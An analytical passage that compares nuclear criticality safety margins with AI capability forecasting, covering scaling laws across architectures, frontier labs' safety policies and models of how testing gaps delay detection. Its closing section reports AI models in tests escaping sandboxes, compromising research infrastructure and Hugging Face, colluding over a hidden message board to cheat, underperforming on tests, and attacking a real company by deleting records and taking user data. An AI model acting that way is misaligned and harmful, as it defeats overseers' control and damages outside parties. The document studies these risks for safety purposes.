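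The strongest hinted forecast has also been checked against only one model, which was trained with 10²³ operations and came close to the forecast. Zhao and colleagues' small models split into two groups depending on their seeds. If large models can do the same, another model trained with the same recipe might not have come close.

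## Whether results carry over to a new architecture

A capability forecast first predicts pretraining loss from training compute, then predicts ability from loss. A developer with a new architecture can repeat the first step by training small models of the new design. Small models mostly lack the abilities that matter, so for the second step the developer will probably have to use the relationship between loss and ability found in older, larger models of a different design. Premise 3 requires both steps to work for the new architecture.

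Criticality analysts face a similar question when they decide whether a planned system is within a method's area of applicability. They know from physics which properties to compare, but AI researchers have no agreed list. The best candidate so far is the training data. Some experiments suggest that two models trained on the same text are similar enough for results to carry over, even if their architectures differ, but other experiments contradict this.

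### From compute to loss

The best design at a small size may not be the best at a large one. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained over 100 models of ten architectures, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, slightly beat the standard transformer at the two smallest sizes on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests (57.1 against 56.9, then 66.2 against 65.3). At about 220 million parameters, it scored lower, with 70.5 against 74.0. When the Performer, a design whose attention needs less computation, grew from 224 million to 739 million parameters, its loss fell by about 3%, compared with about 8% for the standard transformer.

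The standard transformer improved fastest with scale, so most of the surprises were disappointments. A developer who extrapolated from the small models would have expected too much from the large ones, which is the safer mistake. (Tay and colleagues also used much the same training settings for every design, so poor tuning may explain some of the differences.)

The transformer was a surprise in the other direction, because its advantage over the design it replaced grew with compute. That older design, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both designs at very small sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4. They put the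 transformer's advantage at about 77 times for the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017. Extrapolating to 2023, they estimate that even an early transformer had an advantage of about 350 times.

An advantage grows like this when the two designs have different exponents in their scaling laws. Suppose that both have the same irreducible loss and perform equally well at compute C₀. Above the irreducible part, the old design's loss falls as C to the power −γ and the new design's as C to the power −γ′. A new model trained with compute C then matches an old one trained with

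C × (C/C₀)^(γ′/γ − 1)

If γ is 0.10, γ′ is 0.12 and C₀ is 10¹⁹ operations, the new design's advantage is only a factor of 1.6 at 10²⁰ operations. At 10²⁴ operations it is a factor of 10, so the new design matches an old model trained with 10²⁵. A compute limit of 10²⁵ operations that suited the old design would be ten times too high for the new one.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may overlook such an innovation because it looks modest in small experiments. They say a method could even do worse at small scale and better at large scale. They extrapolated their own figures for large models over several orders of magnitude, and a more thorough search for good LSTM settings might narrow the gap. They also found that exponent changes are rare. Removing four later improvements from the transformer together hardly changed its exponent. Most design changes may therefore have little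 effect on a forecast, but an occasional one may make it unusable.

Researchers are still finding changes that affect the exponent. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) started with a shallow network and added layers partway through training. A standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to match the resulting model at 10²⁰ operations, and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹. They project that it would need 2.7 times as much at 10²⁵.

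This would matter less if developers fitted a new law to each design, as Chen and colleagues did. Their law correctly predicted the loss of a 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight times the compute of the largest model in the fit. That is good evidence that a developer can repeat the first step for a new architecture, at least when extrapolating a short distance. But the projection to 10²⁵ operations goes about 67,000 times beyond the fitted models.

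The 7.4-billion-parameter model also matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on several benchmarks using about a twentieth of the compute. The growing design accounts for only a factor of 1.8 in that reduction, based on a comparison with a standard transformer trained by the same team. The rest presumably came from better data and other improvements since 2020. A developer who changes the architecture will often change these too, which makes the old models an even poorer guide to the new one.

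### A design question that small models answered

Lourie and colleagues tested whether experiments on small models could have settled a dispute over where to put a transformer's normalisation layers. The original 2017 design put them after each main operation. Other researchers moved them in front in 2018, but a 2019 study still found the original arrangement better for some translation tasks. In 2020, a theoretical analysis favoured the newer arrangement and largely settled the question.

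Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. They tried 1,151 configurations of the older design and 384 of the newer one, using about as much compute as a handful of runs at a billion parameters. They preferred the newer design, which the field also eventually chose.

This is encouraging, but they already knew the answer, and the two designs contain the same parts in a different order. The older design is hard to tune, which is a good reason to reject it but also a source of error in a safety forecast. Even at the largest size, a large share of its configurations performed about equally poorly, and somebody might later find settings that make the design perform better than the small experiments predicted.

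### From loss to ability

Lourie and colleagues needed only the loss to choose between the two arrangements, because they assumed that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if their loss is equal. They took this assumption from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models. These included Llama, a family of transformers, and Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

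The table below gives some of their results for models with about 420 million parameters. The test loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct answers on five benchmarks, so lower is better.

| Training text | Design | Average loss on five general collections of text | Average loss on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
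| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

All four models predict general text about equally well. Changing the design shifts the test loss by at most 0.16, compared with more than 0.7 for changing the training text. Model size, optimiser settings and the length of text the model processes at once make almost no difference to the relation.

If this held for every architecture, a developer could measure the loss at which transformers become dangerous and apply the same figure to a new architecture, provided the data stayed the same. But the models tested were weak, and Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat random guessing on ARC Challenge, one of the five benchmarks, although its test loss improved smoothly. Averages also hide some differences. On ARC Easy, the two FineWeb-Edu models differed by 0.46 even though they had identical losses on text like their training data.

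Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention two possible exceptions. One is weight tying, in which a model uses the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them. The other is a method that deepens the network during training by copying layers. They still find it "hard to argue" that other architectures would change the relation much.

Some older results suggested otherwise. Tay and colleagues trained all their models on the same text and then fine-tuned them on the tests. The Funnel Transformer, which progressively shortens its internal representation of the text, reached a loss of 1.61 at its largest size and scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE. A standard transformer with the same loss scored 78.3. When the researchers enlarged ALBERT, which reuses one set of parameters in every layer, its loss improved from 2.36 to 2.20 but its score on a reading test fell from 77.1 to 27.3. They had trouble scaling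 this version of ALBERT, so the fall may not be typical of the design.

### Models that reason better than their loss suggests

The worse case for safety is a new design that is more capable than its loss suggests. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, found this in looped transformers. An ordinary transformer passes its input through a stack of layers once, while a looped one passes it through the same layers several times, which allows more steps of calculation without adding parameters.

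One study compared an ordinary model with 24 layers and a billion parameters to a looped model that ran through its 4 layers six times, doing the same amount of computation with a sixth of the parameters. The looped model had a worse loss (2.17 against 2.00) and was worse at recalling facts, but it scored 56.9% against 47.5% on simple reasoning tasks such as following a chain of variables (if a = 1 and c = a, what is c?). Another looped model, which ran through its 12 layers twice, also had a worse loss than the ordinary model but scored 34.3% against 29.3% on mathematics word problems.

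At the same loss, looped and ordinary models recalled facts about equally well, but the looped models did better at mathematics and at answering questions about a supplied text. So models with the same loss can differ in ability, by an amount that depends on the task. If ordinary transformers acquired some dangerous planning skill at a loss of 2.0, a looped model might acquire it at 2.1 or 2.2, before a developer who was waiting for 2.0 took any action.

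The effect can also occur without a new architecture. Saunshi and colleagues kept the ordinary 24-layer model but added a term to its training that encouraged blocks of layers to resemble one another. With the best setting, its loss stayed at 2.00, while its mathematics score rose from 29.3% to 36.4% and its score on the simple reasoning tasks rose from 47.5% to 57.2%. Monitoring only loss would have missed this improvement. Other settings gave smaller gains, and the weakest one lowered the score on the simple reasoning tasks.

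*Inside the Loop* (2026) reports a sharper contrast on an artificial task in which a model has to follow links from one item to the next. Looped models learned the task, while ordinary models with the same effective depth and eight times as many parameters failed. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a larger looped language model, with 3.5 billion parameters, that was competitive with non-looped models with tens of billions. A size threshold based on ordinary transformers would therefore be as unreliable as one based on loss.

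### When loss means something different

Some new designs change what researchers can measure. Most language models write one token after another, so researchers can calculate their loss exactly. A diffusion language model starts with masked or scrambled text and refines all of it in parallel. Researchers generally can't calculate its loss exactly, so they use a bound, and each kind of diffusion model has its own.

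*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) found that measured loss was informative within one family of models but misleading between families. The researchers trained several designs with 1.7 billion parameters. One of them, Duo, had a worse loss than both the ordinary model and the leading diffusion design, but after fine-tuning it did better than either on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. A nuclear experimenter who replaced the detector halfway through an inverse multiplication plot would have a similar problem, but could at least calibrate the new detector against the old one.

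Some differences appear only on particular tasks. Llama and Mamba matched on short questions, but a design without attention may struggle to find a detail in a long document. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that linear layers, which include Mamba's and need less compute than attention, are good at knowledge and at very short contexts. But they are much slower than attention at learning to recall something from more than a few hundred tokens earlier. Many recent models therefore combine linear layers with attention.

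*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared six such hybrids with an ordinary transformer. All seven had nearly the same loss at every amount of training. On a measure of how well they used long documents, the hybrids differed a lot early in training and later converged. The slowest to improve was a hybrid whose efficient attention layers covered the previous 2,048 tokens. Those layers supplied enough context for most predictions, so training put less pressure on the full attention layers to use text from further back.

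A developer who tested this hybrid after a short training run might conclude that the design was bad at long documents, which would be wrong for a fully trained model. The developer could not have predicted the improvement from the loss. Measuring the ability directly worked better than inferring it from loss. Qiao and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the long-document measure itself, and it agreed well with the results for two designs at a larger size.

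Equal loss therefore seems to mean similar ability when designs differ modestly and the tasks are short. This can fail when a design allows more steps of reasoning or changes how the model accesses earlier text. Analysts in the nuclear industry can calculate in advance how similar two systems are. The closest equivalent in AI is a check by Lourie and colleagues, who plotted accuracy against loss on several tasks and found that their two designs fell on one curve. A developer could run this check on any new architecture, and a looped model would probably fail it on reasoning tasks. But the check works only for tasks that small models can already do, such as ARC Easy, so two designs could share a curve there and diverge later on a dangerous task.

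### Capability added after pretraining

Developers continue to improve a model after pretraining. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes whatever led to success more likely. Developers may also let the model write out its reasoning at length before it answers, or give it tools such as a web browser and a way to run programs. The pretraining loss was measured before any of this, so it can't reflect the gains.

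Each method can improve a model's performance in a different way without changing its pretraining loss. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps lets it do more before it answers. Tools can do work that the model does badly and can also check its attempts. Suppose that a model writes a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, in 5% of attempts. If it can test each one, it has about a 92% chance of finding at least one that works in 50 independent attempts. If reinforcement learning then raises the success rate to 20%, the model needs only about 12 attempts for a slightly better chance.

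Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that moving from conventional to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. By that estimate, a reasoning model pretrained with 10²⁴ operations could match a conventional one pretrained with 10²⁵, though each use would cost more. The gain may be larger for some skills than for others, but the estimate is a single average and doesn't show which.

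Researchers can forecast a little of this. Saunshi and colleagues found that the accuracy of looped models follows a simple law,

accuracy = α × log D + β

where D is the effective depth, meaning the number of layers times the number of passes through them, and α and β are constants for each group of tasks. Every doubling of D adds the same number of points. But they trained a separate model for each number of passes, from 1 to 12. That is different from taking a finished model and letting it think for longer. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the scaling of looped language models as unreliable when they get extra computation at use, including in Ouro, a family of looped models with up to 2.6 billion parameters.

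Forecasts for reinforcement learning and agent tools would matter more, since developers rely heavily on both. Gundlach and colleagues study neither, but say the benefits of both could also depend on scale. If larger models gain more from reinforcement learning than small ones do, a developer who extrapolated the average gain from small models would underestimate the gain for larger ones. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score and Meta's forecast for Llama 3 both started from pretraining compute, so they don't help predict these gains. It may be better to treat a forecast from pretraining as a minimum for what the finished system can do.

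### The record at the frontier

The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single index and tracks the best models over time. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applies a version of this method to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write exploits. The scores had followed a straight line since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anyone relying on the trend would have expected this level of ability around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

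Epoch AI was much less certain of a gain in discovering flaws, a separate skill. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one real low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. So even within cybersecurity, one ability can improve much faster than its past trend while another may not.

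The UK's AI Security Institute found similarly uneven progress. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reports continued improvement on separate hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed one of these simulated attacks in full in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. Modest gains on each step could produce a jump like this, as they do when a scoring rule requires ten correct steps in a row.

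Epoch AI's account doesn't attribute the jump to a new architecture. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* argues that the jump wasn't a break in the trend, given the model's size and the time elapsed, though the renewed ability to build larger models effectively was. If this is right, someone who knew how much compute Anthropic was using might have predicted the result with an ordinary scaling law. A trend plotted against time relies on developers enlarging their models at the usual pace, so it can fail even when the models' design hasn't changed.

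Epoch AI also clears up a disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Some published tests used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic released in April was much stronger. Several of the benchmarks first used to compare the models were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference until harder ones appeared.

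## The safety margins AI developers have used

Developers can forecast a large model's loss well, but their forecasts of its abilities are often wrong, and a new architecture may cause new kinds of errors. Premise 4 requires a margin big enough to absorb these errors. Several AI companies have published something like a margin in policies that specify when to test a model and when to add safeguards or stop.

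### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in training methods. If a better method gets the same result from half the compute, a model trained that way has an effective compute of twice what was actually used.

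Anthropic would test for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute grew by a factor of 4, including partway through training. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. As a safety buffer, it aimed to design the tests to give a warning while the model was still a factor of 6 below the level of concern.

Suppose the dangerous level is 6 units of effective compute, so the tests should give a warning from 1 unit upwards. In the worst case, staff test the model at 0.99 units and see no warning. The next test is due at 3.96 units, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 before the dangerous level. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval between tests so that training could safely continue while staff ran them, but that factor also has to cover any error in the level at which the warning comes.

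That is a small allowance. In the earlier invented example, a model became dangerous at a loss of 2.3, and the irreducible loss was 2. A model with a sixth of the compute would have a loss of about 2.4. The whole buffer therefore corresponds to a difference of 0.1 in loss, and a factor of 1.5 corresponds to about 0.02. Snell and colleagues' forecasts of sudden jumps, which are among the better ones, were accurate only to within 0.1.

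Anthropic also had to turn the buffer into a pass mark on a test. For autonomous abilities, it listed five example tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing at least half the tasks triggered the warning. Anthropic chose the 50% mark to implement the buffer, but relating that mark to a factor of 6 in compute would require a scaling law for those tasks.

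With so few tasks, chance also affects the result. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try has a 65% chance of passing any one task. If the tasks are independent, its chance of passing at least three of the five is about 77%, so the test would miss such a model nearly a quarter of the time.

### Gains from better elicitation

A test shows only the abilities that testers managed to bring out of a model, a process called elicitation, and somebody may later bring out more. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this by counting a model as dangerous if further work, at less than 1% of the cost of training it, would make it dangerous. The policy also counted a model as passing a test if it succeeded one time in ten, because Anthropic expected that somebody could easily raise that rate.

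Some gains are larger than the buffer. Ho and Berg estimate that the move to reasoning models brought a tenfold gain. A gain of that size would take a model from just below the warning level, which is a sixth of the dangerous level, to about 1.7 times the dangerous level. Tests run every three months would detect this only afterwards, which is too late if somebody has already stolen the model.

Testers can also leave out simple methods. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason in writing. It judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

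By May 2025, Anthropic required testers to assume the resources of a realistic attacker and to use versions of the model without the safety training that might hide its abilities. They also had to leave headroom for improvements in the months after testing, though Anthropic called these "very difficult" to estimate. Anthropic measured the accumulation of new techniques in calendar time because it had no better metric. Six months of small refinements therefore counted the same as six months that included the invention of reasoning models.

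### From a number to a judgment

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer should be. It kept the fourfold testing interval but extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods.

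A review of the first year under the policy had already found that, in one domain, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later. This defence is reasonable if capabilities improve smoothly, but a margin is most useful when an ability appears suddenly.

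The 2025 version instead required Anthropic staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, and to forecast informally how more training and better elicitation would change the results. If a model was only just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual factor of 4. If staff couldn't make the argument, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

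This last rule is similar to the one at Chelyabinsk-70, where staff had to assume that every unmeasured system was critical. It is probably the best feature of the policy because it doesn't require knowing exactly where the threshold is, though it only helps if the safeguards exist and work. Anthropic reports that when models approached a threshold and it was unsure whether they had passed it, it put the stronger safeguards in place.

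### Early-warning tests and alert levels

An easier test can also provide a margin. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic used software tasks of two to eight hours as a checkpoint on the way to automated AI research. Anthropic would test for the full threshold only once a model could do a wide range of these tasks. This is safe if any model able to automate AI research could also do them.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, it described "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold set below the critical level. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) added that it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches the critical level. This gives some protection if the alert comes late, provided the measures are strong enough for a model that has already crossed the critical level.

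The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds tracked capability levels in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls these levels an improvement but finds the governance section thin. Google DeepMind's staff still make the main judgments, with little outside accountability.

OpenAI's framework is similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the policies describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the companies compare with their test results. Each company decides how far below the threshold to act.

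METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are still well behind the leaders, has the most explicit design. It starts with cheap benchmarks. A company may treat its model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk if the model scores below the leading models of early 2024 on general tests, scores well below both those models and human experts on tests related to dangerous abilities, and was not specially trained on chemical or biological data. The company also fits scaling laws to forecast how much compute would take its models past these scores.

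If a model fails any of the conditions, the company moves to more thorough tests, which it repeats after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. Before enlarging a leading model, the company must write a safety case arguing that the next increase won't cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. A third party has to approve the case, and the company may not train beyond the amount the approved case allows.

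METR also asks the company to publish two sets of scores. One set is low enough that the company is confident a model scoring below it isn't dangerous. The other is the company's best estimate of what a model at the dangerous level would score. The gap between them is a safety margin that outsiders can see and criticise, which makes it better than an undisclosed buffer.

METR leaves the pass marks blank for each company to fill in, and its reference scores show that there may be little room for a safety margin. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. A company could set its mark at 50%, well below the experts' score, but nobody has measured how much more compute it takes to get from a model that scores 50% to one that can help make a weapon.

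### How gaps in testing delay detection

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of testing. The model places all dangers on a single scale, where higher numbers are worse. Each test can detect danger at some point on the scale, and the estimated danger is the highest level detected. The model has no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

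The model also has a sensitivity, k, for each part of the scale. (This k has nothing to do with neutrons.) More or better tests make k larger. If k is constant and an AI system has gone a distance d beyond the threshold, the probability that no test has yet detected the crossing is

P(missed) = e^(−k × d)

If k varies, the exponent is the sum of k times distance for each stretch. In the examples below, the threshold is at 5 and the scale ends at 10. The delay is how far past the threshold the tests detect the crossing, averaged over only the cases where they detect it.

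| Tests | k from 5 to 6 | k from 6 to 10 | Chance of missing the crossing altogether | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense throughout | 2 | 2 | practically 0 | 0.5 |
| Sparse throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 |
| Dense, then very few | 2 | 0.1 | 9% | just under 0.5 |
| Sparse, then very few | 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 |
| Very few, then dense | 0.1 | 2 | practically 0 | about 1.5 |

The fourth case is much worse than the second, even though its average delay is slightly shorter. Its tests miss two crossings in five, and the average leaves those out. A company that reported only how quickly it had caught past crossings could mislead itself in this way.

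If no tests cover the range just above the threshold, developers won't detect the crossing until the system reaches the far end of that range. Tests concentrated well above the threshold will probably detect the crossing eventually but give little warning beforehand. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers. They also simulate a company that cuts its spending on new tests under competitive pressure. Its estimates stay accurate for a while, because the early tests still cover the systems it is building, and then fall far behind.

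The same formula shows why the size of a buffer means little unless we also know how sensitive the tests are. Suppose, for illustration, that one unit of danger corresponds to a doubling of effective compute, so a factor of 6 is about 2.6 units. If the tests begin to apply at one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute, sparse tests (k = 0.5) would still miss the approach 27% of the time, and dense ones (k = 2) less than 1% of the time.

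Nobody seems to know these sensitivities. Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, and they found it hard to infer real ones from published tests by METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group. Dangers also don't fit neatly on one scale. A system could deliberately do badly on a test, which would lower k most for the most capable systems.

### Margins that depend on competitors

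In the 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training larger models, or delay releasing them, whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for the next level. This tied the safety margin to a specific action that didn't depend on what other companies did.

Anthropic changed this in version 3.0, in February 2026. It gave three main reasons: its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards. For example, the research organisation RAND describes its own highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

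Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, which Anthropic uses as an example of normal progress, models would use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months, or in about five at twice that pace.

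Under the current version, 3.4, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its commitments to delay apply to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, and they depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
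- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In other situations, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing but has not committed to it. It reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and analyses individual models between reports if they are significantly more capable. The policy no longer sets a buffer or a testing interval in effective compute.

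Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the world may end up less safe. That may be true, but it is an argument about who should build dangerous models and has no bearing on how close a given model is to being dangerous. A nuclear plant can't raise its upper subcritical limit on the grounds that another plant has a higher one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make a commitment it won't keep. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

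### Comparison with the criticality margin

The upper subcritical limit has separate terms for bias, uncertainty in the bias and unidentified errors. Anthropic's factor of 6 had to cover all of these and the gap between tests.

In AI testing, the main source of bias is weak elicitation, which makes models look less capable than they are. Developers have no equivalent of the critical experiments that analysts use to measure bias, but they could partly measure it by retesting old models with new elicitation techniques and publishing how much the scores rise. If scores on a dangerous task typically rose within a year of the first test by as much as they would from a fivefold increase in compute, developers could base one term of the margin on that figure.

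Anthropic's first policy also treated errors on the side of caution differently from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If a test gave a warning but staff concluded that the model wasn't close to dangerous and that the test was too cautious, with a buffer greater than 6, Anthropic would write new tests before training continued. The NRC's 2001 guide doesn't allow analysts to raise the limit to compensate when they find that their code errs on the side of caution.

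Criticality analysts subtract an amount for uncertainty that grows when experiments are few or their results are scattered. None of the AI intervals works this way. The factor of 4 is the same whether a company has trained two similar models or twenty, and whether repeated tests agree or disagree.

Judging how similar two models are is harder still. Anthropic planned to track effective compute using a model's performance on text relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science, and called the choice of method an open research question. This approach assumes that models with equal performance on text are equally dangerous, which Saunshi and colleagues' looped transformers give reason to doubt. Under METR's template, a company can sometimes rule out a capability by comparing a model's general abilities with those of a model it has already tested. This is sensible for two similar transformers,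 but there is no agreed score for how similar they must be.

The NRC's margin for unknown errors, usually 0.05, is also a convention. But it is added to measured terms, and the NRC expects more evidence from a company that wants a smaller margin. In Anthropic's worst case, the margin for unknown errors was whatever remained of the factor of 1.5 after the tests had been run.

### Objections to the developers' margins

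Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), object that AI companies choose their own thresholds and don't justify them. They contrast this with the nuclear industry, where the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of one in 10,000 on a person's yearly risk of death, and a design target of one in 100 million. Starr thought technical experts should estimate risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now both estimate the risks and decide which to accept, using undefined words such as "catastrophe".

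They also point to safety integrity levels, which specify how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. At the lowest level it may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times, and at the highest between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a warning fails less than once in 100 times, a developer would need about 300 successful tests in a row. Each test would need a different model that really was at the warning level, and no company has nearly that many such models.

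Khlaaf and Myers West focus mainly on military uses of AI and doubt that general capability tests can establish safety at all. Their point about who decides seems right, and it applies to every margin described above. The demand for numbers is harder to meet, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that a company could produce a figure like one in a million without learning much about its model. The NRC can't generally quantify the chance that its margin fails either, but it is independent of the companies it regulates and can refuse a licence.

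Another objection is that a buffer helps a company decide when to stop but not how to continue. Most plants that process nuclear fuel never need to reach k = 1, so they can stay below a limit permanently. An AI company usually intends to build the more capable model, so it eventually has to adopt stricter safeguards. If it waits for a warning, it has to make that change under pressure. It might be safer to make the change well before any test requires it.

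The company also has to decide what to do when the forecast is uncertain. Suppose its researchers think there is a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase will set off the warning. A rule about buffers doesn't settle whether 10% is low enough to proceed. The company can make the tests more sensitive, so that they respond earlier, but this causes more false alarms and more delay. This is partly an engineering problem, as defenders of buffers argue, but someone still has to choose how much delay to accept.

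Developers reply that an early, imperfect margin is better than none, and that they can revise it as they learn. Anthropic compared its first policy to "building the airplane while flying it", because the models it was preparing for didn't exist yet. Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic reports that the policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The reviews also exposed weak tests that the company might otherwise have overlooked.

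The revisions, however, have not brought the margin any closer to being based on measurement. Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer because it still lacked the evidence needed to set one.

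## Whether AI tests can stay below the threshold

Premise 5 is that experiments below the threshold are harmless. This is clearly true of scaling-law experiments on very small models, since a network with 4 million parameters that only predicts text can't break into a computer or help anyone make a weapon. But a developer has to test much larger models to learn about those abilities. In 2026, models from four companies broke into real organisations' systems during tests.

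### Training, testing and release

Training, testing and release are separate events with different risks. Training creates the capability, and from then on somebody could steal the model. If training includes reinforcement learning with tools, the model also takes actions while it is being trained. Testing for a dangerous capability means asking the model to use it, often with the usual safeguards switched off so they don't hide what the model can do. Release makes the model available to many people, some of whom will try to misuse it.

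Testing a finished model can prevent a dangerous release, but by then the model has already been trained. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the High level, and during development for one that reaches the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and its *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that it did. OpenAI had already built the model by then, so the tests found the threshold only after Astra had crossed it. A pile starts to run away as soon as it passes k = 1, but Astra did nothing by itself on crossing the threshold, so OpenAI had time to tighten its security.

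OpenAI also did something closer to the criticality method. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it ran smaller-scale training and tests to see how the models behaved.

Weaker models may not show the behaviour that matters. OpenAI describes earlier models that stopped when they met an obstacle and a newer one that often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Tests on the earlier models would have been safer, but they wouldn't have revealed this behaviour. A low score also may not mean low capability, because a model may underperform on a test, as OpenAI reported in November 2026.

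A developer can compromise by testing copies saved partway through training. This catches a new ability sooner, but an early copy isn't necessarily safe to test. One of the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), they were trying to cheat on the test and had been helping one another through an internal message board without OpenAI's knowledge.

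This prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth in records that the first search had missed. In every case, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's computers. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

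| Model | Consequences | How the model responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four runs, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
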